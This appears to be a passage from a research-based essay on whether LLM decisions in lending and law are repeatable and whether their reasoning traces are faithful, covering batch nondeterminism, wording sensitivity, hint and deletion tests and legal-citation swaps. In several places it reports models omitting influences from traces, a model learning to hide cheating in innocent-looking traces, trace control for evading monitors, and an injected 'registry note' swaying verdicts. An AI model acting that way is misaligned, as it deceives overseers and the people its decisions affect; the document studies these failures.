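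Even when a service does respect the setting, rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which a computer adds the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 + 4, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 4 + 4, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show the same effect in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in language models.

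Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains why the order changes between runs:

1. A provider saves time by processing several customers' requests together in a batch.
2. The size of the batch depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment.
3. The graphics processor (GPU) adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. With many requests, each of its cores can compute a whole sum. With few, it may split one long sum among several cores and combine the parts.
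4. The rounding therefore differs, and the logits change slightly.

Other customers affect the model's output on Miller's application only through the amount of traffic they send, which neither Miller nor the lender can see or control. None of their text enters the application.

When two tokens have almost the same probability, a slight change in the logits can change which one the model picks. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one run gave "have" a probability of 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have". With a different hardware set-up, "know" had the higher probability.

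Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how often this happens in a small model. They processed texts alone and then in batches of 32, and compared the model's top choice at 32,640 positions. The top choice changed at 62 positions (0.19%), and at each of these the gap between the two leading logits had been below 0.05. Miller's gap is 0.8, so rounding would be unlikely to reverse a one-letter answer.

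A reasoning trace is more vulnerable because it contains hundreds of tokens, and a change in any one alters the text that every later token depends on. If each token has an independent 0.19% chance of changing, a 500-token trace has a 61% chance of at least one change. Thinking Machines Lab asked an open-weight model about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different responses. All 1,000 responses matched for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

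Most changes in output across runs, wordings and versions are harmless, and a reasoning trace can change without changing the decision. The decision is most likely to change when the case is close. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a decision model graded the same answers five times, and every verdict that changed had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6. Instability would therefore mostly affect borderline applicants, who also have the most to gain from contesting a decision.

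### Making a model repeatable

Engineers can remove the effect of batch size by using batch-invariant kernels. A kernel is a small program that performs one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a GPU. A batch-invariant kernel adds the numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. When Thinking Machines Lab used these kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. Suzuki ran an open-weight model on a private server, with eight programs sending requests at once. The output varied on 58 of 70 prompts with ordinary kernels and on none with batch-invariant ones.

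These kernels are slower because they don't use some of the GPU's shortcuts. Suzuki's test took 18% longer with them. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% for SGLang, a popular program for running language models. Thinking Machines Lab's own test took 42 seconds instead of 26.

Selective verification is a faster alternative. In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) let the model generate text at its usual speed, then have it recompute the latest tokens in groups of a fixed size, so that numbers are always added in the same order. If the two versions match, the system releases the text. Otherwise, it keeps the part before the mismatch, takes the recomputed token and continues from there. Only requests that need repeatable output go through this check. When one request in 11 did, the system produced 911 tokens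 per second, compared with 931 when repeatability was not enforced. SGLang's batch-invariant mode slowed all 11 requests and produced 415 tokens per second.

A third remedy is to compute with 32-bit numbers, which keep more digits. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that no tokens changed with this format, but they estimate that it roughly doubles memory use and computation.

A lender can make random draws repeatable by recording the seed, the number that starts the random number generator. SGLang's deterministic mode supports this at any temperature.

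Determinism is an engineering choice, at least for organizations that run their own models. Suzuki's pipeline, which handled every step from reading scanned pages to writing the assessment, reproduced all 776 assessments exactly after interruptions, on other days and on a second machine with the same type of GPU. On a different type of GPU, 34 of the 776 changed. A bank that rents a proprietary model cannot install batch-invariant kernels itself, so it depends on what the provider offers.

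Making a close decision repeatable does not make it less arbitrary. Suppose a model is almost evenly split on a loan application, and because of rounding, adding the same numbers in one order leads to approval and in another to denial. A lender that fixes the order that leads to denial will get the same answer every time, but the applicant still lost because of rounding. Fixing the random seed has the same drawback, since seed 41 might deny a loan that seed 42 would approve. Repeatability does let an investigator reproduce the decision and test it. If changing one fact then changes the answer, run-to-run noise cannot be the reason.

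### The same case in different words

A perfectly repeatable model can still give a different answer when an application is reworded, because the input has changed. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) tested this by making nine kinds of changes to patients' messages that should not affect medical advice. These included typos, extra spaces, capital letters, exclamation marks, an uncertain or colorful tone, and changes to the patient's gender where it was medically irrelevant. Four models then advised whether the patient should manage the problem at home, see a doctor or have tests.

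Gourabathina and colleagues found that, averaged over the models, a typical change to a message shifted the advice about managing at home by 7% to 9%. Colorful language shifted it by 12.9%, but that result is harder to interpret because another language model rewrote the messages and may have altered their meaning or made the symptoms sound different. Extra spaces, inserted by simple editing rules, cannot change the medical facts, yet they still shifted the advice by 6.4%. They also led to about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients.

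GPT-4 was the most capable of the four models, so these figures may not hold for current ones. But *StabilityBench* (2026) reports that adding incidental personal details to a conversation still changes leading models' answers, both from right to wrong and the reverse.

A test of whether rewording a question changes the answers also has to allow for variation between runs. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (2026) describes a suitable design for health questions about bird flu. The researchers sent each of 15 questions 30 times in its original wording and 30 times in each of five rewordings. If the answers differ more between wordings than between repeats of one wording, the wording has an effect.

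In law, people with opposing interests may choose the wording. In a US insurance dispute, a court had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping", and Judge Kevin Newsom asked language models what the word ordinarily means. Purushothama, Min and colleagues tested that practice in *Prompting from the bench* (2025), using 138 insurance scenarios and 15 models. They put each question in nine forms, such as "yes or no?", "no or yes?", and a choice between two options in either order. These small changes could lead to very different conclusions, and the models' answers matched those of ordinary people moderately at best. A lawyer could try several versions of a question and show the judge only the one that gave a helpful answer.

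Rewording seems to matter most in borderline cases. In *Not Self-Decidable*, Rhodes (2026) asked models whether a fixed procedure could check a given rule or whether the rule needed human judgment. After a rewording that kept the meaning, Claude Opus changed its answer on 33% of borderline rules and 5% of clear ones. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44% and 7%. The size of the effect depended on the model and the method of rewording.

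This matters for matched-pair audits too, because changing a name also changes the text. In the mortgage study, the 22 decisions that changed with the name might reflect sensitivity to any change in the text rather than to race. An auditor can check by swapping one White name for another and counting how many decisions change.

### Changes between versions

Providers can change a hosted model without telling its users. *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) repeated the same scientific prediction task over 18 months and found that GPT-4o's error at one point differed from its average by 43%. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested whether models could apply eligibility rules with nested exceptions, and several of its results failed to repeat six weeks later with the same prompts.

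Knowing which model was used may not be enough to tell how much its output varies. In Suzuki's tests, Claude Haiku 4.5's text varied on 31 of 70 prompts through Anthropic's own service but on only two through Amazon's, with the same version and settings.

If Miller complains six months after the denial, the lender may no longer have access to the model that made the decision. Rerunning the application with a higher income would show how the current model responds, but the earlier one might have responded differently. A lender that uses an open-weight model can keep a copy of the weights and software, though it would need the same type of GPU to reproduce every answer. It should also save the documents and database records that the model received, because a fixed seed does not stop a database from changing (Hydari and Iqbal, *The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

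### Explaining one of two possible verdicts

Instability across runs limits what an explanation can show. The loan-to-value ratio in Miller's denial letter may be a real cause, for instance if it raised the probability of denial from 5% to 31%. But the ratio would be the same in the 69% of runs that would have ended in approval, so it cannot explain why this run ended in denial.

A faithful account would describe the whole range of answers, for example by stating that the model approves this application in about 14 of 20 runs. Counterfactuals should also be stated this way, because "The model would have approved the loan at an income of $95,000" could mean that approval becomes certain or that its probability rises from 69% to 80%, and a single rerun cannot show which.

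If a model can write a sound legal argument for either party, the quality of one argument is no evidence that the model could not have reached the other verdict. A reader who sees only one answer cannot tell that the decision was close. A law firm or lender could also rerun the model until it got the verdict it wanted, then file the accompanying reasons. The filed text would not reveal the earlier runs, so an honest record has to include the number of runs.

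Defenders of these systems can reply that human judges vary too. The judges who heard the cases in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's study had disagreed on every one. Models may even be more uniform than people. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models graded the same Thai bar exam essays. Where the grading rules gave no guidance, the examiners split between two reasonable readings, while 22 of the models matched or came close to the majority's reading.

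This is a good reason not to demand perfect stability from a model. But disagreement between judges is different from one decision-maker's answers varying by chance. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention that Virginia's supreme court removed from the bench a judge who had settled a child custody question by tossing a coin. A split appeals panel also publishes its disagreement, so the losing party can see that the case was close and use the dissent's arguments in a further appeal. Someone who receives a single answer from a model doesn't learn whether the case was close or what the opposing arguments were.

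A lender could treat disagreement between the model's answers as a warning. It could run each application 20 times with slight changes in wording and send any case with split answers to an underwriter. If the model gives a one-letter answer without a reasoning trace, the probabilities from a single run would show how evenly it was split on that wording. The underwriter would decide the close cases and give reasons, as the judge had to do for the sentence in Loomis.

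## Whether reasoning traces are faithful

The argument's fourth premise treats reasoning traces as part of the remedy for unreliable explanations. A model writes its trace before its answer, so the trace can influence the answer. But the trace may also have no effect, and it may omit something that mattered more. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiment, none of the 63 traces mentioned race or gender as a factor, although the decisions changed with the candidate's name. Researchers have studied such omissions mostly with exam questions, where it is easier to establish what changed an answer.

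### The four conditions

Barez and colleagues call their conditions for a faithful trace causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. One of their examples is a school problem: find the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. A typical trace squares both sides, adds the squares to get 169, takes the square root to get a third side of 13 cm, and adds the three sides to get 30 cm. Such a trace can fail each condition:

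- Causal relevance fails if somebody changes "13 cm" to "16 cm" in the trace and the model still answers 30 cm.
- Causal dependence fails if the prompt contains the false line "5 + 12 + 13 = 32" and the model now answers 32 cm, after the same squares and roots and without mentioning the line.
- Completeness fails in the same case, because the trace leaves out the line that determined the answer.
- Soundness fails if the trace finds the third side by adding 5 and 12, even if the model really worked that way.

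Barez and colleagues write that soundness is not strictly required, but they also write that all four conditions are jointly necessary. The claim that soundness is not strictly required is easier to defend, and most experiments test the other three conditions. None of the four requires a full record of the computation, so the triangle trace can be faithful without describing how the model multiplied 12 by 12.

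### The hint test and the deletion test

Researchers test a trace by changing something and watching the answer. In a hint test, they plant a reason themselves:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that points to a different option, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C."
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to the hinted option.
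4. They count how many of those traces acknowledge the hint.

Suppose a model answers 200 questions, switches to the hinted option on 40 of them, and mentions the hint in 10 of those 40 traces. Its score is

$$\frac{10}{40} = 25\%$$

The score excludes the other 160 questions, because the hint did not visibly change the answer, so 25% is not the share of all the model's traces that are faithful. Some of the 40 switches may be due to chance. If eight of those answers would have changed anyway, a trace that omits the hint is accurate in those eight cases, and the corrected score is 10 out of 32, or 31%.

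In a deletion test, the researcher removes or alters a step in a finished trace, lets the model answer from the edited version, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, the model was probably using that step. If it does not, the model may have reached its answer some other way.

### Early results

Barez and colleagues describe an influential 2023 hint test by Turpin and colleagues, who arranged the answer options in a prompt's example questions so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that letter even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces contained detailed arguments for the wrong answers and no mention of the pattern.

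In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran deletion tests on a model with 175 billion parameters. They cut each trace off after every sentence and asked for an answer at each point. The full trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Writing a trace also improved accuracy more in algebra, raising it from 28% to 43%, while on the easiest science questions the model scored 96% with or without one.

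Lanham and colleagues also inserted mistakes into reasoning traces. One problem stated that 30% of a population own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four, so the correct answer was 7.2% of the population. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the trace, the model calculated 6% from the altered line and chose the option 4.67%. In this case the stated arithmetic clearly affected the answer.

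A reasoning trace can be accurate even if it did not influence the model's answer. Lanham and colleagues acknowledge that a model could reach an answer first and then write down the reasons that led to it. Deletion tests show whether the trace influenced the answer, which is only part of faithfulness.

Later hint tests used models trained to reason at length. According to Barez and colleagues, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that when a model followed a hint, its reasoning trace mentioned the hint about 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and about 39% for DeepSeek-R1. An auditor relying on Claude's traces would have missed the hint's influence in about three-quarters of those cases.

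### Unfaithful traces without planted hints

A lender's prompt would not normally contain a planted answer, so these results might be weak evidence about ordinary use. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2026) looked for unfaithful traces on plainly worded questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", in which exactly one answer should be yes, and asked each of 15 leading models every question ten times.

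Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, was asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It correctly answered no in 198 of 200 runs, citing the hemispheres the two places are in. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrongly answered no in 126 of 200 runs. One of those traces contained the argument that "south of" is not meaningful for places on different continents. Either trace might persuade a reader who had not seen the other.

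Arcuschin and colleagues counted a question pair as unfaithful only if the model did much worse on one version and its errors matched a general tendency to answer yes or no on that type of question. By this measure, 13.5% of pairs were unfaithful for GPT-4o-mini, 0.37% for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. These rates cannot be compared with the hint scores, which look far worse, because the pair rates are shares of all questions, most of which the model got right, while a hint score covers only answers that the hint changed. The pair test also detects only traces that lead to a contradiction.

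Some of the flagged traces may faithfully report factual mistakes. In a typical model, about half of the flagged pairs differed only in the facts cited, such as two release dates for the same film. If the order of the names changed which date the model recalled, each trace could accurately report the date the model used. Inconsistent recall does not explain the roughly 18% of flagged pairs in which the facts stayed the same and only the argument changed. The researchers also estimate that about 2% of their questions remained ambiguous, which could account for some of the lowest rates.

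The second experiment used problems from the Putnam competition, a difficult university mathematics exam. One problem asks for which whole numbers $n$ the equation $2a^n+3b^n=4c^n$ has solutions in positive whole numbers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet tried one set of numbers for $n=2$, which didn't work. It then wrote that a "careful examination of the constraints" ruled out every $n$ from 2 upwards. The trace contained no such examination, but the final answer was correct. In a separate conversation, the same model classified that step as invalid. In all three pairs tested, the model trained to reason took such shortcuts less often than the ordinary model from the same developer.

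Arcuschin and colleagues conclude that traces are better for spotting unreliable answers than for certifying good ones. For a lender, an illogical trace would be a good reason to send an application to an underwriter, but a logical one would not show that the decision was fair.

### What reaches the user

In the largest of these hint tests, *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 exam questions with six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The models changed their answer to match a text hint 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4, serving as judge, found that 69.7% of the traces from those runs acknowledged the hint. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's parameter count barely predicted it.

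Young also searched the traces and final answers separately for words such as "professor" or "grader", which appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers.

| Model | Traces that mention the hint | Final answers that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 93.8% | 9.2% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |

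GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, usually mentioned the hints in its reasoning traces but never in its final answers. This strongly supports giving investigators the trace as well as the letter the applicant receives.

Young interprets the gap as models suppressing what they recognize internally, but the evidence does not establish this. The prompt required the models to select exactly one answer, so many of them may have replied briefly and left out all their reasons. The word search is also crude, because a trace can mention a professor without giving the professor's opinion as a reason. A fairer test of suppression would require a full written justification and check whether the hint appears in it.

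### Current frontier models

Comparable figures for the leading models of late 2026 do not exist. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by mid-October and found that none reports a full set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic publishes a score for unfaithful reasoning, which shows that the problem persists but is shrinking in its more powerful models. OpenAI's results suggest that GPT-6 Astra's traces are less faithful than its predecessor's in some situations. Google DeepMind has studied faithfulness separately but does not systematically include it in its safety reports.

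OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that Astra can control the content of its trace better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information. Most of this evidence comes from tests where OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring, so it shows what Astra can do more than what it does when assessing a loan application. Davies and Bearman also point out that a model that can control its trace need not do so. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

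Traces may now contain less, even without concealment. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) reports that Astra performs elementary steps internally and writes out only the crucial ones. Such a trace could still satisfy Barez and colleagues, who ask only for the parts that made a difference. But a step too easy for the model to write down could be important to the applicant, such as an inference from a county to a likely income. Customers cannot normally check, because developers of closed models hide the raw traces.

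There is also a more favorable result. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) measures whether a model's explanation helps somebody predict its answers to similar questions. A second model makes the predictions, once with the explanation and once without it:

$$\text{gain} = \text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without explanation}$$

If the second model predicts 70 of 100 answers without the explanation and 80 with it, the gain is 10 percentage points. The study covered 18 frontier models and found that explanations help, so they contain information about how a model behaves. But a gain does not rule out a serious omission. An explanation that cites Miller's loan-to-value ratio could improve predictions for most applicants and still leave out a factor that affects only a few.

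### Why traces and computation diverge

A trace is a single sequence of text, while a transformer does many computations at once in every layer. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3, for which a model might recall the answer as a fact, recognize 24 from the eight times table, and carry out the division, all in parallel. A trace that describes long division covers at most one of these processes. Researchers who examined Claude 3.5 Haiku's internals found that it solved 36 + 59 partly with a kind of lookup table, although it described the method taught in schools. Such omissions make an account incomplete, but the part it includes may still be true.

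Models also often have several routes to the same answer. A model asked for the square root of 144 may remember that 12 × 12 = 144 and also be able to calculate the root. If a researcher deletes one route from the trace, the model can still reach the answer by the other. The model may have used the deleted step in the original run and needed the other route only after the deletion, so Barez and colleagues can be wrong to treat that step as causally irrelevant.

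Sometimes a model has largely settled on its answer before it writes the trace. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports that Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative, because the model keeps writing long after it has settled on its answer. Other researchers have used probes, which are small classifiers trained to read one piece of information from a model's activations. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes an experiment by Mirtaheri and Belkin in which probes predicted whether a model would use a hint before the model had written a word. The probes' predictions were as good as those of a second language model that read the entire trace. Arcuschin and colleagues found that the lean towards yes or no was partly present in the activations before the reasoning began.

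However, an answer that a probe can predict may still change. Miller's underwriter might guess from the first page that a file will end in denial, but the remaining pages could still change the outcome. The probe results show that the decision often doesn't start in the trace, but they don't rule out that the trace affects it.

How faithful a trace is depends heavily on the difficulty of the task. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites research suggesting that traces tend to be faithful when a model needs them to perform well, which fits Lanham and colleagues' results for algebra. A model can choose between "A" and "B" on a mortgage application without writing a trace, so any trace it does write is probably less trustworthy than one for a long calculation.

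Training can make traces more or less faithful. Barez and colleagues cite a comparison by Chua and Evans in which DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason, mentioned hints 59% of the time, against 7% for DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same developer. They also describe an experiment by Baker and colleagues, who penalized a model for traces that revealed cheating. The model learned to write innocent-looking traces and went on cheating. Similarly, if a bank trained its own model to avoid mentioning race in its traces, race could still influence the model's decisions.

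### How reliable the tests are

The score on a hint test depends heavily on who or what reads the traces. Young (2026), in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, scored the same 10,276 traces in several ways. One method searched for set phrases, then sent traces without a match to a panel of three language models. Another asked Claude Sonnet 4 whether the answer depended on the hint.

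| Content of the hint | Phrase search and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|
| An expert believes the answer is C | 97.3% | 53.9% |
| The model chose C in an earlier conversation | 68.6% | 35.5% |
| A data tag lists C as the answer | 60.4% | 69.9% |
| The grading software expects C | 80.6% | 77.7% |
| Somebody got C from a stolen answer key | 88.4% | 79.4% |
| All hints | 82.6% | 69.7% |

Most of the disagreement concerns traces that mention a hint without presenting it as a reason. A trace might begin "The professor suggests C, but I will work this out independently" and then give an argument for C. The phrase search counts this as faithful, but a strict judge does not. The strict reading seems more useful for accountability, because the experiment has shown that the answer changed with the hint, and a reader who believed the claim of independence would be misled.

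The choice of method can also change which model appears more faithful. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models by the phrase search and panel, but seventh by Claude's judgments. Nobody checked either method against human labels, so a bank that wanted the most faithful model would not know which ranking to trust. Scores vary even more across studies. DeepSeek-R1 has scored 39%, 59%, 74.8% and 94.8%, although those studies also used different hints and possibly different versions of the model.

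Another problem with deletion tests, which Barez and colleagues regard as unsolved, is that an edited trace may be unlike anything the model would write. If a researcher replaces a page of reasoning with dots and the answer changes, the missing reasoning may have been important, or the dots may have confused the model. Lanham and colleagues saw a hint of such confusion when longer rows of dots slightly lowered accuracy on two sets of questions. A deletion test can therefore overstate a trace's importance because of this confusion, or understate it because of backup routes.

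*Would this change your answer?* (2026) points out that hint tests cover only the influence that the tester planted. It describes a broader method, which changes prompts in many ways and compares the model's behavior with its explanations. Used on a small reasoning model with no planted hints, the method found traces that left out important parts of a decision.

### Incomplete or unfaithful

The most developed defense of traces is *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, in which Zaman and Srivastava argue that hint tests misclassify incomplete traces as unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result in three small models. When a hint changed a model's answer, at least 80% of the traces did not mention the hint. When they replaced those traces with three dots, more than 20% of the answers changed in many settings, and 60% changed in one, so the models had been using a good share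 of the supposedly unfaithful text.

They also gave the models more chances. If a trace omits the hint only because it is a short summary, some other run should mention it. With the professor's hint, the chance that at least one of 16 runs from Gemma-3-4B mentioned it was close to 90%. That sounds reassuring, but it takes very little to reach such a figure. If each run has the same 13% chance of mentioning the hint, then

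$$1-(1-0.13)^{16} \approx 0.89$$

An applicant usually gets one decision with one trace, and 87% of such traces would omit the hint. Extra runs barely helped the small models when hints were hidden in data tags or in the layout of the options.

Zaman and Srivastava's strongest evidence comes from separating two ways a hint can affect an answer. It can affect the answer directly, or it can change the trace, which then affects the answer. To measure the effect through the trace, they took a trace the model had written with the hint, removed the hint from the question, and let the model answer from that trace. Suppose the hinted option has a probability of 10% when the model is given the question without the hint and the trace it wrote for that question. If swapping in the trace written with the hint raises the probability to 40%, the effect through the trace is 30 percentage points. If adding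 the hint to the question but keeping the original trace raises it to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points.

The professor's hint clearly affected answers through the reasoning trace in all three small models and on all three sets of questions, even though the traces did not mention the hint. The traces therefore helped produce the answers, rather than being added after the decision was made.

Zaman and Srivastava report a weakness in their own measurements. The language model that checked whether traces mentioned the hint found only 31% of the mentions that people found, and only 36% of the mentions it reported were real. They repeated the deletion tests using only traces that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusions.

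Zaman and Srivastava have shown that a missing hint does not make a trace worthless. Their distinction does more to defend traces than to support accountability, because Barez and colleagues' definition already excuses minor omissions, and a hint that reverses the answer is not minor. In the hiring experiment, the stated objection to the man's military background may well have helped cause his rejection, although the woman's identical résumé earned a recommendation. Miller's county could likewise lead the model to write a harsher paragraph about debt. Every sentence in that paragraph might then be a real cause of the denial, but Miller would still not learn that the county had led to it.

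## Reasoning traces in legal and medical decisions

Many researchers who build tools for hospitals and courts rely on reasoning traces to explain the tools' decisions. Barez and colleagues examined 1,000 papers from April 2024 to June 2025 whose abstracts mention chains of thought. In 217 of them, a central method or safety argument would fail if the traces were unfaithful. The proportion was 14 of 35 in medicine and 3 of 13 in law and finance. One such medical system might estimate the likelihood of lung cancer from a chest scan and present its trace as the reason a doctor can trust the estimate.

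These numbers are rough. With only 13 papers on law and finance, the true share in those fields could plausibly be anywhere from 8% to 50%. The overall figure may be too high, because GPT-4o sorted the papers from excerpts. When Barez and colleagues sorted 100 random papers by hand, they rejected 10 that GPT-4o had counted as relying on traces. GPT-4o would normally count about 22 in a sample of that size, so the true overall share might be closer to 12%, unless GPT-4o also missed some papers that do rely on traces.

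### Swapping the legal authority

A legal reasoning trace usually names an authority, such as a treaty article, a precedent or a contract clause, and readers tend to assume that the verdict follows from it. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) tested this assumption by replacing the authority while keeping the facts of the case fixed.

To test whether a model applies the legal article it cites, researchers use an invented case in which prison staff read a detainee's private medical correspondence without consent. They first ask the model whether this violates Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private and family life. They then ask whether the same facts violate Article 3, which prohibits torture and inhuman treatment. A model that applies the articles should find a violation of Article 8 but not of Article 3. If it finds a violation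 both times, it may be reacting to the facts alone, even though each reasoning trace names the right article.

Sadhu and colleagues ran the test on seven open-weight models with 8 to 70 billion parameters, using four collections of legal documents.

| Documents | What changed between the two versions | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| ECHR: cases from the European Court of Human Rights | The article in question | 31.0% to 65.5% |
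| SCOTUS: US Supreme Court opinions | The area of law the model had to confirm or reject | 30.0% to 76.7% |
| ContractNLI: non-disclosure agreements | The obligation the model had to look for | 43.3% to 50.0% |
| CaseHOLD: excerpts from US court decisions | The name of the cited precedent, which became "Doe v. Roe" | 0.0% to 21.7% |

The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs, but the prompt had told them to name it. Neither size nor legal training solved the problem. The 70-billion-parameter model changed its verdict in 76.7% of SCOTUS cases but only 40.0% of ECHR cases, and a model trained for legal reasoning did no better overall than the general-purpose ones.

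### What an unchanged verdict means

An unchanged verdict can be correct. For example, if a prisoner complains only about a delayed trial, the facts violate neither Article 8 nor Article 3, and a careful model should answer "no violation" for both. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases where the right answers differ. A model that was always correct would change its verdict in every one of these cases. The table shows how often five models changed their verdicts.

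| Model | ECHR | SCOTUS | ContractNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48.1% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51.9% | 36.7% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.3% | 51.7% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21.4% | 46.7% | 63.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43.3% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

These figures are well below 100%, but ordinary mistakes account for part of the shortfall. Suppose a model does consult the authority and answers each question correctly with probability $a$. If its mistakes are independent, its verdict changes when it gets both questions right or both wrong, which happens with probability

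$$a^2+(1-a)^2$$

Four of the five models were 73% to 77% accurate on the original contract questions. If they were equally accurate on the altered questions, their verdicts would be expected to change in 61% to 64% of cases. The same calculation gives 51% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was 58% accurate. The contract results are therefore roughly what one would expect from models that read the clause and sometimes get it wrong. Ordinary mistakes do not explain the ECHR results as easily. Qwen3-8B answered 89% of the original Article 8 questions correctly, so its verdict would be expected to change in 80% of cases if it were equally accurate about Article 3. It changed in only 48%, close to the 50% expected from tossing a coin for each verdict.

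Some of the verdict changes may have had nothing to do with the authority. Rewording the ECHR question without altering its meaning changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Replacing Article 8 with Article 3 changed more verdicts in every model, 31.0% to 58.6%, so the article probably has some influence. Using a placeholder with no legal standing changed both Qwen models' verdicts even more often. But "no violation" is a sensible answer when the provision does not exist, so rewording is the fairer comparison.

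The CaseHOLD result is the lowest and the hardest to interpret. In this task, a model reads an excerpt and picks the holding, the legal rule a court laid down, from five options. A lawyer could often do this without seeing the precedent's name, because the rest of the excerpt gives enough information. Sadhu and colleagues accept that the name may be redundant. Still, if removing a citation doesn't change the answer, its presence in the trace is poor evidence of how the model chose.

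The study had only 30 cases for each model and condition, and fewer for the contracts where the right answers differed. Qwen3-14B's original ECHR result of 31.0% has a 95% interval of 13.8% to 48.3%. Qwen3-8B's score of zero on CaseHOLD comes from 18 usable cases, so its true rate could be as high as about 15%. The study is good evidence that naming an authority differs from depending on it, but it is too small to rank the models.

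Sadhu and colleagues also added a false "registry note" to the facts of the ECHR cases, instructing the model to find a violation. Five models gave the instructed verdict in 73.3% to 96.4% of cases, but half the cases were real violations, in which the model might have given that verdict anyway. This rate is therefore not comparable to the rate at which swapping the article changed the verdict, although the researchers emphasize that it is far higher. The note changed the verdict in 18.5% to 41.4% of cases, which is still a serious weakness in a system that reads documents from opposing parties. A trace that cites the correct article would not protect against it.

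### Dating the verdict with a logit lens

If a model settles on a verdict before it considers the law, the legal reasoning in its trace comes too late to matter. Sadhu and colleagues looked for this with a logit lens, a method that estimates which answer a model is leaning towards while it is still writing. The lens takes the step that normally turns a model's final activations into next-token probabilities and applies it to activations from the middle of the trace:

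$$P_t=\text{softmax}\bigl(W_U\cdot \text{LN}(h_t)\bigr)$$

Here $h_t$ is the activations at the end of sentence $t$, LN rescales them, and $W_U$ is the weight matrix that converts them into logits. For a yes-or-no question, the researchers compare the probabilities of "YES" and "NO" after every sentence, even though the model is about to write something else.

They record a leaning only if one answer scores at least 1.5 times as high as the other. The model's commitment is the earliest sentence from which the leaning stays the same until the end. With invented numbers, a five-sentence trace might look like this:

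| Sentence | YES | NO | Leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.28 | None |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.45 | NO |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | YES |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.15 | YES |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.05 | YES |

This model commits at sentence 3. If it first named the contract clause in sentence 1, the name came before the commitment.

In the experiments, no model committed before naming the authority, but the test could hardly have produced any other result. The models usually restated the question, including the authority, in their opening sentence, and the lens took its first reading at the end of that sentence. Sadhu and colleagues acknowledge that the lens could not have detected an earlier commitment.

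The method was also less precise for the ECHR cases, because "VIOLATION" and "NO VIOLATION" each take several tokens. The researchers used a list of keywords to sort the 200 most likely next tokens. Some keywords are common whatever the verdict, so the researchers corrected the counts for this. For one model, the correction changed the estimate of when the model committed to a verdict in 8 of 30 cases.

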